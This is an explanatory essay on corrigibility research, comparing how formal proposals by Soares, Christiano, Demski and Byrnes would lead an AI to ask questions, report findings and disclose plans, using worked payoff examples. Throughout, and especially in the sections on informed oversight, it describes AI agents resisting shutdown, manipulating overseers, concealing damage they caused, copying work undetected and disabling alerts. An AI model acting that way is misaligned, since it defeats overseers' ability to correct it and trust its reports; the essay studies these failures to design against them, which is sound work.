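# Asking, informing and disclosing plans as requirements on corrigible AI: which formal proposals produce them

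## The three behaviours and how to test a proposal for them

In AI safety research, a corrigible AI system is one that accepts correction by its overseer and helps with it. The overseer, also called the programmer, principal, human or user, is the person or group whose instructions and judgements the system should serve. Most mathematical work on corrigibility deals only with switching the system off. Someone who hires a human assistant expects him to stop when told to, but also to ask what she wants when an instruction is ambiguous, to tell her what he has come across that she ought to know, and to say what he is about to do, and why, before he does it. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), has asked for much the same from a corrigible AI. Whether a formal proposal would produce these behaviours depends on the proposal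 and on the behaviour.

### Two lists of what a corrigible AI should do

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion of corrigibility in response to a worry about rational agents. An agent that maximises a utility function U, which assigns a numerical score to each outcome, will usually score better by U if it goes on maximising U in the future. It therefore has an incentive to resist anyone who would change its goal. If it learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, it also has an incentive to mislead them, because telling them its actual goal would prompt them to step in.

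Their definition has four criteria. A corrigible agent must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, "or at least to notify programmers that this breakage has occurred". It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down even as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems, so any new agent it creates must also be corrigible.

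The definition thus included a limited duty to inform from the start. The agent must report the failure of a safety measure if it does not repair the measure itself. None of the four criteria tells the agent to ask anything. Whether the ban on deception adds a further duty to inform depends on how it is read. On a narrow reading, an agent obeys the ban if it never states a falsehood, even if it never volunteers a fact. In *Human Control*, which formalises part of the 2015 definition, Carey and Everitt (2023) read the ban more broadly and count withholding information to avoid shutdown among the main manipulation worries. Even this reading covers withheld information only when withholding it keeps the agent running.

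The formal model then dropped the notification clause. Soares and colleagues reduced the problem to a shutdown button and set five desiderata for the agent's utility function, none of which concerns what the agent tells anyone. The function should (1) make the agent shut down when someone presses the button, (2) give it no incentive to prevent the press, (3) give it no incentive to cause the press, (4) let it build subagents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and (5) otherwise let it pursue its ordinary goal. Soares and colleagues presented the button as a toy model for learning about corrigibility in general, but a good deal of later work has studied the toy model itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the four criteria without the notification clause and sets non-deception, repair and preservation aside as beyond its scope.

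Christiano (2017), in a post also called *Corrigibility*, gave a wider list, using the word "in the broadest possible sense". He wanted AI systems that would help him find out whether he had built the right AI and correct his mistakes; stay informed about the AI's behaviour and avoid unpleasant surprises; make better decisions and clarify his preferences; acquire resources and keep effective control of them; ensure that his AI systems kept doing all this; "and so on". He argued that an agent serving the overseer's short-term preferences would do these things without any special mechanism, but he did not formalise the list.

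One of its items, clarifying one's preferences, means coming to understand them better oneself, and a question from the AI is only one way to do that. Another, staying informed about the AI's behaviour, does not distinguish between what the AI has already done and what it plans to do. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target for Reliable FMs* (2025), a proposal about foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots), lists "Active Transparency" as a separate item alongside the overseer's ability to understand, guide, modify and control the model.

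### Asking, informing and disclosing

Clarification means asking the overseer what they want instead of acting on a guess. Suppose a client tells her decorator to "paint the hall white", and he finds two whites on her sample card. She knows which one she wants and he doesn't, so he rings her before opening a tin.

Informing applies when the AI, rather than the overseer, has the relevant fact. It means telling the overseer, unasked, what the AI has done or learned that bears on her decisions. For example, a plumber who comes to fix a tap sees that the boiler is leaking and tells the owner, who would not have known to ask about it.

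An agent is transparent if it discloses its plans, and its real reasons for them, before acting. For example, a transparent mechanic says that he plans to replace the whole exhaust, although he could patch it, because patching would take him longer. If he said instead that a patch would be unsafe, he would disclose the plan but hide the reason. Transparency in this sense differs from inspection, in which researchers examine a system's internal workings and may learn its plans even if it does not disclose them.

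The behaviours overlap at the edges, but an agent can easily have one without the others. A decorator who rings to ask about the paint may not mention the rot he found behind the skirting board. A plumber who reports on the boiler may not say that he plans to cut off the water all afternoon. An agent can also ask for clarification without disclosing its plan. If it asks "Shall I tidy up the archive?", a user who says yes may not know that she has agreed to a deletion.

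### What an answer is worth

The formal proposals mostly describe the AI as an expected utility maximiser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning rationality in the choice of means to given ends. The agent has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and a probability for each outcome under each action. For every action it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

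EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The agent then takes the action a with the highest total. Soares and colleagues use a version with two actions and, between them, an observation of whether someone has pressed the button. The agent picks its first action knowing that its second can depend on what it observes, so the value of the first includes the value of being able to react. If the first action is a question and the observation is the overseer's reply, the same formula gives the value of asking.

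Decision theorists call the gain from such a reply the value of information, which is the extra utility an agent can obtain by knowing some fact when it decides. *The Value of Information and Control* (2023), part of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, calculates it for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The best policy is worth 77 units with an ordinary forecast and 91 with perfect knowledge of the weather, so the information is worth 14. In the book's fire alarm problem, checking for smoke lowers utility by 20 units and has no direct benefit. The best policy still includes the check after a report of fire, because the decision whether to call for help can then depend on the result.

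Three properties of this quantity matter for clarification. It is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. It is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer was. It is also the most the agent should give up to find out, because a noisy answer is never worth more than a perfect one.

### The folder and the backup

A user tells an assistant to clear out a project folder. The folder contains an archive of earlier versions, and she doesn't specify whether to delete that too. The assistant assigns probability p to her wanting it deleted. Deleting the archive has a utility of +10 if she wants it deleted and −20 if she does not. Leaving it has a utility of 0 either way. Asking her subtracts 1 for the interruption.

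Deleting without asking has an expected value of 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20. If the assistant asks first, it deletes the archive when she says yes, which is worth 10, and leaves it when she says no, which is worth 0. Asking the question subtracts 1 in either case, so the expected value of asking is 10p − 1.

| Probability p that she wants it deleted | Ask first | Delete | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
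| 0.05 | −0.5 | −18.5 | 0 | Leave |
| 0.30 | 2 | −11 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.60 | 5 | −2 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 7 | 4 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.97 | 8.7 | 9.1 | 0 | Delete |

Asking is better than leaving the archive alone when p is above 0.1, and better than deleting it when p is below 0.95. At p = 0.6, the assistant's best option without asking is to leave the archive alone, which has an expected value of 0. Asking would have an expected value of 6 if it carried no penalty, so the value of information is 6. Subtracting the penalty of 1 for asking leaves a net gain of 5.

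The upper threshold depends on the harm a wrong deletion would do. If that harm is L, asking beats deleting when (1 − p) × L is more than 1. The threshold is therefore 0.95 when L is 20 and 0.995 when L is 200. Asking at the right times also depends on the assistant's probabilities being accurate. With L at 20, an assistant that puts p at 0.97 deletes without asking and expects a result of 9.1. If users who give this instruction want the archive gone only 60 per cent of the time, the average result is −2, whereas asking would have averaged 5. An overconfident agent can therefore calculate that it should not ask in the cases where it most needs to.

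The value of the information also depends on how accurately she answers. If she misreads the question and answers wrongly one time in ten, that value at p = 0.6 falls from 6 to 4.6, which is still well above the penalty for asking.

In the second part of the example, the assistant is working in the folder when it notices that the backup of the user's other files has failed. The archive was never in that backup, so the payoffs for deleting it do not change. Telling the user about the failure subtracts 0.5 from the payoff, but adds 4 if she can repair the backup. The message is therefore worth 3.5 if she can repair it and −0.5 if she cannot. An assistant that assigns probability q to her being able to repair it should tell her when 4q − 0.5 is positive, which means when q is above 1/8.

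The arithmetic looks the same as before, but the information now goes from the assistant to her. The assistant already knows about the backup, and the backup doesn't affect any decision it has to make about the folder. Telling her improves her decision, so the case for doing it depends on whether her gain of 4 counts in the assistant's objective. If the objective covers only the folder, sending the message just lowers the objective by 0.5, and silence is optimal. The same assistant would ask about the archive at p = 0.6, and for sound reasons, so an agent can be excellent at asking and still report nothing.

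The example gives no payoffs for transparency. The nearest equivalent is a notice, before the deletion, that lists the files and gives the reason for removing them. The value of that notice depends on whether the user would object and could still stop the deletion. An objection is useful information to an assistant with her payoffs, much like a "no" to a question, but an obstacle to an assistant with some other goal. Disclosure is therefore probably the hardest of the behaviours to get from an objective alone, because it matters most where the agent's goal differs from the overseer's.

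### Derived, required, trained or absent

An AI can come to ask, inform or disclose in different ways, some of which justify more confidence than others. A behaviour is derived if it follows from an objective that does not mention it. Asking at p = 0.6 is derived because the payoffs contain no reward for asking, only a penalty.

Designers who dislike the threshold at 0.95 could add a penalty of 50 for any deletion the user has not confirmed. The assistant would then ask at every p above 0.1, but this behaviour counts as required because the designers wrote it in. Soares and colleagues object to penalties for deception and manipulation because an agent with an incentive to mislead its programmers will search for ways to do so that fall outside the definition of "deception". In the folder example, the loophole would be a question worded so that a busy user says yes. The objection is strongest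 where the agent's goal differs from the overseer's, since an assistant that shares her payoffs gains nothing from a loophole. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single reward function, summed over time, can satisfy all five of the shutdown desiderata across a broad class of decision problems. It instead uses separate objectives in strict order of rank, with safety ahead of the task, so that no gain on the task can compensate for breaching a safety objective. As with other required behaviours, the result still depends on how well the safety objectives are worded.

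A model learns a trained behaviour from examples and ratings. The evidence for the behaviour is how the model acted in tests, but it may act differently in situations unlike those of its training. Christiano expected models to learn corrigible reasoning, and he granted that such reasoning might therefore fail to be robust or reliable. If a proposal offers none of these routes to a behaviour, the behaviour is absent.

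The label means little without its assumptions. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is uncertain about its own goal and has instructions to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. The agent has reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist being turned off by people who wanted the drugging to stop. Its curiosity serves its goal and is of no use to the overseer, because the agent treats what she says as data about satisfaction, with no authority over that goal. Carey and Everitt add that corrigibility as they define it, which includes a condition on the human called vigilance, is a property of an agent paired with a particular human. They also define it by behaviour and its consequences, whereas the 2015 criteria concern what the agent attempts. A tester can check behaviour without access to the agent's internals, though good behaviour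 in a test does not settle what incentives the agent has.

Testing a proposal means asking, for each behaviour, whether it is derived, required, trained or absent, and what must be true of the agent's objective, its beliefs and the overseer for that answer to hold. In the folder example, at p = 0.6, asking is derived, provided that the payoffs are the user's own, the probability is about right and her answers are mostly reliable. Telling her about the backup is derived only if the objective also includes her gain from the repair, and disclosure of the plan is absent.

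## The approval-directed agent

Christiano's claim that a corrigible AI needs no special mechanism for asking or informing rests on a family of designs he calls act-based. An act-based agent serves the overseer's short-term preferences about its actions and has no long-term goal of its own. His main example is the approval-directed agent. *Approval directed agents*, the post in which he sets it out, has two characters: a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur chooses each action as follows:

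1. He considers each action open to him.
2. He predicts how Hugh would rate that action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to think about it.
3. If he is unsure what Hugh would say, he works out the expected rating.
4. He takes the action with the highest expected rating, then starts again for the next decision.

For an action a with possible ratings r, the expected rating is

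R(a) = Σ P(r | a) × r

The formula has the same form as expected utility, but the numbers in it are Hugh's ratings of the action. Hugh may well think about outcomes when he rates the action, but Arthur has no outcome scores of his own.

In Christiano's proposal, this rating is hypothetical, which leaves Hugh free to do other things. It also lets Arthur imagine a Hugh with much more time than the real one, and with computers, assistants and hindsight to help him. Arthur can also imagine Hugh rating very small steps. In chess, Hugh might rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore, rather than the final move, and the resulting system could be much smarter than Hugh. For any single decision, though, Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits how good the decision can be.

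Christiano prefers to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. He worries that if Hugh thought for a very long time, he might come to care less about the real world or conclude that he was living in a simulation.

### Imitation learners and narrow value learners

*Act based agents*, a later post by Christiano, groups approval-directed agents with imitation learners and narrow value learners. An imitation learner takes the action that the user would tell it to take. A narrow value learner works out what the user is currently trying to do and takes the action the user would prefer given that goal. Christiano's example in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* is a system that learns that he wants an appointment on Tuesday and that he does not want to inconvenience anyone. An ambitious value learner would instead learn his preferences about the distant future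 and might pursue them for years by means he would never have chosen.

These designs treat questions differently. In the folder example, an imitation learner, taken literally, has little reason to ask about the archive. The user knows whether she wants it deleted, so any instruction she gave would be "delete it" or "leave it". The learner asks only if it predicts she would say "check with me first", which people say about whole classes of action but seldom about a case they have already decided.

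A narrow value learner has two reasons to ask its user questions. The first is again the value of information, since her answer helps it do what she is trying to do. The second is that she may want to stay in effective control of her AI systems, which Christiano lists among the instrumental goals such a learner could pick up. He says these systems can keep querying their users as circumstances change, but adds the condition "if that's what their users would prefer".

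### The argument "by construction"

Christiano's 2017 post on corrigibility relies on the same condition. He calls an agent benign if it optimises in accordance with our preferences. An act-based agent considers our short-term preferences, including our preference that it be corrigible. If we are on average unhappy with how corrigible a benign act-based agent is, then "by construction it is mistaken about our short-term preferences". So if the overseer wants such an agent to ask when it is in doubt, tell her what it has found and show her its plans, and it does none of these, it has misjudged her preferences.

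Christiano applies the argument to the off switch. An act-based agent turns off when the overseer presses the switch because she prefers that it turn off. The agent doesn't need to treat the press as evidence about its goal, and its designers don't need to balance its incentives. He gives a similar answer to the worry that rational agents will protect their goals from modification. The overseer also has preferences about modifying the agent, and the agent serves them.

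He contrasts this with an agent that shares the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to them. If their values differed slightly, the agent and overseer would become adversaries, and the agent would stop accepting correction when she most needed it to. An act-based agent accepts correction because the overseer currently wants it to, regardless of what it believes about the long run.

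Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 corrigibility paper, imagined an AI that considers taking the user's brain apart to learn everything it contains about what she wants. An agent that cares only about the value of information might judge the operation worthwhile. By contrast, an approval-directed agent predicts how she would rate the operation, which doesn't require a detailed model of her. Christiano discusses the case in *Abstract approval-direction* and says that the desired behaviour "seems almost immediate" in his framework.

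### The folder with ratings

Suppose the user rates actions in line with the payoffs in the folder example. Adding 20 to each payoff turns them into marks out of 30 (dividing by 30 would put them on Christiano's scale). Deleting the archive gets 30 marks if she wants it gone and 0 if she does not. Leaving it gets 20 either way. Asking first leads to the action she wants but loses one mark for the interruption, so it gets 29 or 19. If the assistant assigns a probability p of 0.6 to her wanting the archive deleted, the expected marks are 18 for deleting, 20 for leaving and 25 for asking. The assistant therefore asks, and it does so over the same range of p as it did with payoffs.

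If she takes off k marks instead of one, asking is better than leaving when p is above k/10, and better than deleting when p is below 1 − k/20.

| Her attitude to a question | Values of p at which the agent asks |
|---|---|
| Adds 1 mark | All |
| Takes off 1 mark | 0.10 to 0.95 |
| Takes off 3 marks | 0.30 to 0.85 |
| Takes off 6 marks | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Takes off 7 marks | None |

The agent's uncertainty and the harm of a wrong deletion are the same in every row. The rows differ only in how much she likes being asked questions, and this difference changes the agent's behavior from always asking to never asking.

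How Hugh rates actions also matters. Christiano says that in a simple environment Hugh can give the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, but gives an example where this goes wrong. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Driving across is 99 per cent likely to be the best action, so it has the highest expected rating, and Arthur drives.

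The same scheme would stop the agent from asking about the archive. The user knows what she wants, so for her either deleting or leaving the archive is always better than asking, and asking gets 0 for any p. At p = 0.6 the agent deletes the archive, which is the worst of the three options under the original payoffs.

Christiano suggests two remedies and would use both. Hugh can give the top rating to the action that is best given what Arthur knows, or he can make the ratings reflect how good or bad each possible outcome would be. The marks out of 30 follow the second scheme. Under the first, the question would get full marks at p = 0.6, but only if the user could tell that the agent was that unsure. Christiano notes that rating is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and why. The agent may therefore have to be somewhat open about its thinking before the ratings can lead it to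 ask sensible questions.

Ratings change the result for the failed backup because they are not limited to the folder. If the user would want to know that the backup failed, telling her gets a higher rating than staying silent.

This works only if the imagined user knows that the backup has failed and remembers that the real user doesn't. Christiano's question to Hugh meets the first condition, because it supposes that Hugh understands the situation. If the agent instead predicted what the user would say today, without knowing about the failure, she would see nothing wrong with its silence. Christiano has given a similar reason for counting what people would want on reflection rather than what they say when asked. A user who can't tell whether she is well informed can hardly state a useful preference about staying that way.

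Whether Arthur, the approval-directed agent, discloses his plans also depends on what Hugh, his overseer, would want. In *Act based agents*, Christiano pictures a process in which no action goes ahead unless people understand how it helps them. But in the approval-directed procedure, the explanation has to satisfy only the Hugh that Arthur imagines. Arthur tells the real Hugh about the plan only if he predicts that Hugh would want to hear about it.

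### Derived, or moved into the overseer?

Asking, informing and disclosing plans all technically count as derived, since Arthur's rule, "take the action Hugh would rate highest", mentions none of them. They depend on Hugh's ratings. If Hugh hates interruptions, the same design produces an agent that guesses instead of asking. If he would rather not hear bad news, the agent keeps it from him. Neither agent has made a mistake by Christiano's standard. He acknowledges this dependence on the overseer, claiming that a benign act-based agent will be robustly corrigible "if we want it to be".

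The argument has to assume that the overseer wants the agent to ask, inform and disclose its plans, because it derives all three behaviours from that wish. The assumption is reasonable for someone who has just hired an assistant. It is less safe once the assistant has asked her forty questions in a day, because she may start to give low ratings to questions that protect her.

Christiano recognises the problem, at least for questions. He recommends that in high-stakes settings Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh, even when Arthur correctly knows what Hugh wants. Arthur will then also ask when he only thinks he knows. In the folder example, an agent that wrongly put p at 0.97 deleted the archive without asking. If the user took off half a mark for a question instead of a whole one, the same agent would expect 29.2 marks for asking and 29.1 for deleting, so it would ask.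 It would still be overconfident, but the user would not lose the archive as a result. This is the design's best answer to an agent that misjudges its own uncertainty. But it depends on someone telling the overseer how to rate, so the asking here is closer to a required behaviour than a derived one.

The design still has an advantage over a written rule against unconfirmed deletions. An agent could satisfy such a rule by asking a vague question, if the answer met the rule's definition of "confirmed". An approval-directed agent has no such definition to exploit, because it has to predict what the user would think of the question if they knew why it was vague.

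Christiano also thinks careless rating does limited harm. He expects that if Hugh were so apathetic that he evaluated actions only superficially, the agent would behave lackadaisically rather than pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. Hugh would soon notice, unless he had approved of actions that hid the mistake. This seems right for an agent whose sloppy work Hugh can see, but it is less convincing for one that fails to report things, since Hugh may not find out what he has missed.

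### Is it easy to predict that someone is being misled?

The argument by construction shows that neglecting the overseer's wishes would be a prediction error. Christiano argues separately that this error is unlikely. He says an agent does not need a very accurate model of people to predict that they want a robot to turn off when they press the off button, or that they do not want to hear lies. If an agent is considering an action precisely because it is manipulative, it should have no trouble predicting that the overseer would object.

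Yudkowsky objects that this judgement of what is easy is very anthropocentric. People find it obvious that someone would resent being misled because they are people themselves, and a machine that learned about humans from outside might not. Christiano replies that the comparison does not depend on who makes it. Working out a strategically deceptive plan is complex, while deciding whether a described plan misleads somebody is relatively easy, so an agent that can do the first should be able to do the second. He adds that agents get better at prediction as they get smarter, and that we should see plenty of evidence on the question long before they are superintelligent.

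Christiano has also recounted a more specific version of the objection. A system that learns to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, under a slightly wrong notion of utility that it has learned from them. It might then kill its users because doing so scores highest on that notion. Christiano answers that this would be an objectively bad prediction of what people approve of. He thinks the real issue is how hard it is for the system to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain, and neither man has shown how hard that is.

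Christiano's reply is strongest for obvious cases. He argues plausibly that an agent will predict an objection to lying or to disabling the off switch. Predicting whether this user would want to be asked about this archive on a busy afternoon is much harder, because the answer varies between people and from day to day, and nothing in his argument makes it easy. The argument also depends on a description of the plan that includes the misleading part, and he limits it to situations like those the agent met in training. In other situations the predictor itself may fail, and for these he looks to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system go wrong and train it on them.

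Even an imperfect agent might improve, because an overseer would want it to understand her better. Christiano builds on this to argue more broadly that roughly corrigible agents tend to become more corrigible.

### Does choosing the top rating bring the search back?

Arthur still picks the action with the highest score, so critics have asked whether he is an ordinary goal-directed agent whose goal is approval, with the usual incentive to trick whoever gives it. Issa Rice collects several forms of this doubt in *Possibility of act-based agents*. One is that an agent that maximises approval is still a maximiser. Another is that the best way to predict a human may involve machinery inside the predictor that itself plans towards ends, and this machinery might eventually overpower the approval-directed layer around it.

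Suppose Arthur could show a simulated Hugh a description of every possible action. If he searched far enough, he would probably find one that Hugh rated highly for a bad reason, perhaps because it was too complicated for Hugh to follow. This could happen even if Arthur wanted nothing from Hugh, because a wide search for high ratings finds the rater's mistakes as well as good actions.

Christiano's main reply is to make the search itself approval-directed. Arthur would then perform each step of his reasoning because Hugh would rate that step highly, and Hugh would not approve of looking for errors in his own ratings. Arthur can't choose every step this way, since predicting Hugh's view of a calculation takes further calculation. At the lowest level, a program follows its next instruction. Christiano accepts this and points out that the same is true of goal-directed programs.

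Rice also summarises the reply that if Arthur rates one action at a time, he can carry out a scheme to brainwash Hugh only if each step would win high approval by itself. Rice observes that this depends on what counts as one action. Larger actions involve more planning within them, and Rice notes that Christiano sometimes treats something as large as "help me stay in control" as a single action.

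Christiano left open whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it. He called this probably the most important follow-up question and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

### The verdict she will give and the verdict she gives now

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) explains more clearly what separates Arthur from an agent that seeks approval. A standard reinforcement learner predicts the reward it will receive and acts to maximise it. It therefore has an incentive to wirehead, meaning to tamper with whatever supplies the reward. An observation-utility agent avoids this by scoring plans with its current utility function. If it considers rewriting that function to give higher scores, it judges the change by the current function and finds no benefit in it.

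This deals with what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem appears when the agent's utility depends on a person, as in "how much the human likes the plan". The agent can then raise its utility by manipulating the human, without changing the utility function. An approval-directed agent applies the earlier method with the human's judgement in place of the utility function. It maximises her approval of individual actions and does not plan to maximise her approval overall.

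An agent that wants the user to be satisfied at the end of the day could ask "Shall I tidy up the archive?", delete everything in the folder when she says yes, and never mention it. She will be satisfied because she won't know. An agent that judges the plan by her present verdict predicts what she would think of it now if she knew its purpose, and she would hate it. This difference matters even more for informing and disclosing than for asking, because concealing a plan can improve her later verdict but not her present verdict on the concealment.

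One version of Christiano's own proposal may give Arthur a reason to manipulate Hugh. In this version, which learns from examples, Hugh can rate past actions, and Arthur takes the action he predicts Hugh would rate highest. Christiano says that Arthur will make no effort to manipulate these judgements, but also that Arthur is predicting what Hugh will say in the future, which depends on what Arthur does now. It seems that a single action could therefore get a high predicted rating by changing Hugh's mind before he rated it. Christiano thought the idea promising but would not have used it in a high-stakes situation.

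### Byrnes's restatement and the two problems he leaves open

*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Steven Byrnes, March 2026) takes up Demski's comparison. IDA stands for Iterated Distillation and Amplification, the training scheme by which Christiano hoped to build approval-directed agents. Byrnes doesn't believe IDA would work very well, and he wants to keep the idea of approval-direction without it. In his version of the comparison, an agent that maximises the output of a human evaluation will manipulate or deceive the human to get a high score. If the agent instead evaluates its plans by the judgement of the human as she currently is, the plan "brainwash the human" gets a low score and the agent drops it.

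Byrnes thinks that people sometimes work this way. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and is proud of being honest himself. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, but he wouldn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. The trick might well impress the real Hugh later, but Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it now, and that imagined reaction influences his decision. Byrnes traces Alex's pride to an innate drive that he calls Approval Reward, and he suggests that something similar might be possible in an AI built on the same principles as the brain. The example shows that a capable mind can judge its plans this way, but not that the judgement always prevails. Byrnes says in a footnote that Alex might go ahead with the trick if other motives outweighed his pride.

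Byrnes describes two difficulties, which he credits to Demski, and solves neither. The first is that the agent has to use a learned stand-in for the human, whose judgments may differ from hers. No human can inspect an AI's plans one by one, because there would be billions or trillions of them, framed in terms of a world-model that she can't read. Alex has the same problem, since he acts on his belief about what Hugh values, and the real Hugh may not care about honesty at all. This is a practical worry for the three behaviours, because a stand-in that has wrongly learned that the user dislikes being interrupted will mark down every question, including the one that would have exposed the mistake.

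In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes argues with himself over whether imagined approval can last without contact with real approval. His pessimistic side says that people go badly wrong when they have unchecked power or no social contact. His optimistic side replies that the need for such contact may be a setting that engineers could adjust. In an earlier comment on his *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes wrote that he had "strong concerns" about whether Approval Reward would work in an AI with general, human-level abilities, but no proof that it could not.

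The second difficulty is the limit of the overseer's knowledge. Demski had framed it as a question of competition, asking how an agent that seeks approval for single actions could keep up with systems that plan ahead. Byrnes argues that once the agent consults a simulated overseer as it reasons, it can't easily pursue an idea that she would be unable to assess. In his example, an AI working on advanced nanotechnology wonders about "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The real overseer has no idea what the phrase means, so the simulated one can't give a sensible rating. A reader of the post suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated overseer understands, and having her reject any plan that it cannot explain. The agent would then have to explain itself before it acted, though only to the simulated overseer. Byrnes asks whether either problem has a solution and answers,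 "I don't know!"

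## When the overseer knows less than the agent

Byrnes's second difficulty goes back to the informed oversight problem, which Christiano posed and named in 2016. An overseer has to rate an agent's action, but the agent knows something about the action that she does not. To rate it properly, she would have to learn everything the agent knows about how good the action is.

In the approval-directed procedure, Arthur imagines a Hugh who understands the situation. This seems to avoid the problem only as far as Arthur can predict what such a Hugh would say, and in practice he learns that from the ratings of a real person, who may have machines to help her. If she has never understood a certain kind of situation, Arthur can't learn from her ratings what she would have thought if she had.

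### The picture that may be a copy

Christiano gives the example of an agent that has to draw an original picture but instead takes an existing one, changes a few things and hands it in. He assumes that the overseer is smarter than the agent and makes good decisions, but she may still give the picture full marks. To detect the copying, she would have to compare the picture with every one it might have come from, whereas the agent needed to look at only one.

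Rating works if the overseer is better informed than the agent about what is good, because the agent's best guess at her rating is then also its best guess at how good the action is. A smarter overseer seems likely to meet this condition, but the agent has evidence about the action that she may lack, namely the computation that produced it.

Other ways of training the agent have the same problem. In one form of imitation learning, a second program (the discriminator) judges whether a picture came from the agent or the overseer, and the agent earns reward by fooling it. Recognising a copy is just as hard for the discriminator as for the overseer. Designers can't solve this by giving the discriminator access to the agent's internals, because that would reveal whose picture it was judging. They could instead infer a reward function from the overseer's behaviour and use it in place of her judgement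 to score the agent, but that function may be as easy to fool as she is.

In a later example with higher stakes, Christiano describes a network owner who wants an AI to protect her from attack, so she rewards it whenever it seems that nobody has attacked her. The AI searches for actions that will lead her to conclude she is safe, and one of these is to disable whatever would have alerted her. She could watch every bit that crossed the network and still not know what the bits were for, so seeing everything the AI sees is not enough if she understands less of it than the AI does.

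### The folder when the user never finds out

Suppose the user in the folder example can repair the failed backup, so that a report is worth 3.5 marks, and she rates the assistant at the end of the day on what she has seen. If the backup failed on its own, the assistant gains nothing by staying silent, so it tells her. Her ignorance does no harm in this case, as long as she gives credit for useful news.

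Now suppose the assistant itself broke the backup while clearing the folder, and she takes off 10 marks for the damage if she knows who caused it.

| | Assistant stays silent | Assistant reports the damage |
|---|---|---|
| She would find out anyway | −10 | −6.5 |
| She finds out only if told | 0 | −6.5 |

In the first row, the assistant loses the 10 marks whether or not it reports, and reporting is still worth 3.5. In the second row, it loses them only if it reports, so silence is better by 6.5 marks. Disclosing plans has the same problem. An artist that announces "I am going to copy this picture" will get a lower rating than one that just copies it.

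She might be lenient about damage that the assistant admits. If she takes off f marks for it, a report scores 3.5 − f and silence scores 0, so the assistant reports only when f is below 3.5. But leaving the backup alone also scores 0, so at any f low enough to get a report, the assistant does best by breaking the backup on purpose and then reporting it. Choosing a different f doesn't solve this, because concealed damage and no damage look the same to her and get the same marks.

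Even an occasional independent check helps a great deal. Suppose the user inspects the backup one day in five and takes off 20 marks if she finds damage that the assistant hasn't mentioned. Silence then has an expected score of −4, and any f between 3.5 and 7.5 makes the assistant report damage without giving it an incentive to cause damage. Checking a picture for plagiarism or network traffic for sabotage is harder than inspecting a backup. Researchers have since proved in a formal model that training on human ratings can reward an AI for hiding its errors.

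### Having the agent show its work

Christiano's first remedy was to let the overseer see how the agent arrived at its action. This can be easy if the agent has an attention mechanism, a component that selects which inputs to draw on, because the designers can tell her which painting it was looking at. But an agent may have memorised the painting during training and produce the copy from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The designers then have no record of it looking at the original to show her.

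For those cases he considered training the agent to produce an explanation along with each action. The artist would hand in its picture together with the training images most like it. He saw that this gives the agent two conflicting aims, because useful information will sometimes lower the rating. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders considers a version in which the agent maximises the sum of the overseer's rating and a measure of how informative the explanation is. The two aims still conflict. If the copied picture gets 9 marks when the overseer thinks it is original and 2 when she learns that it is a copy, the agent will point to the original only if doing so earns more than 7 marks for informativeness. With a bonus that large, the agent may start choosing actions for the explanations they allow, much as the assistant broke the backup to report it.

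*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* proposes a different change to the objective. The agent chooses a probability for each action and gets a bonus for making those probabilities more even. The bonus has to be small enough that the agent still does the task well and large enough that only one solution is optimal. The post's author was unsure whether a suitable size always exists and how well the method would work in general.

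Christiano also hoped that openness would protect the overseer from actions that exploit her biases. If the agent explains that it picked an action because she has a blind spot, she can allow for the blind spot. One commenter objected that training favours whatever scores well, and a line of thought on an unrelated subject might happen to trigger a flaw in her judgement. The agent's honest account of its reasons would leave out the flaw because the agent never considered it. Another researcher replied that the overseer could inspect successive versions of the agent during training and retrain from a point before the flaw began to matter, though this requires her to recognise the flaw.

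### Marking down what she cannot follow

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked Christiano why the overseer can't just give a low rating to any action whose rationale she doesn't understand. That would limit the agent to her level, but Christiano planned to raise her level anyway by having earlier AI systems help her.

Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. An AI might propose a design for a particle accelerator and support it with a physical argument that nobody can follow. If the overseer refuses, she gives up that design and every other good idea like it. By the time her assistants can explain it, the agent will have moved on to even harder designs. Less careful developers would accept the design, and he wanted an approach that could compete with theirs. He also doubted that "only accept what you understand" was a clear rule, because every action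 has many consequences that the overseer understands and many that she doesn't.

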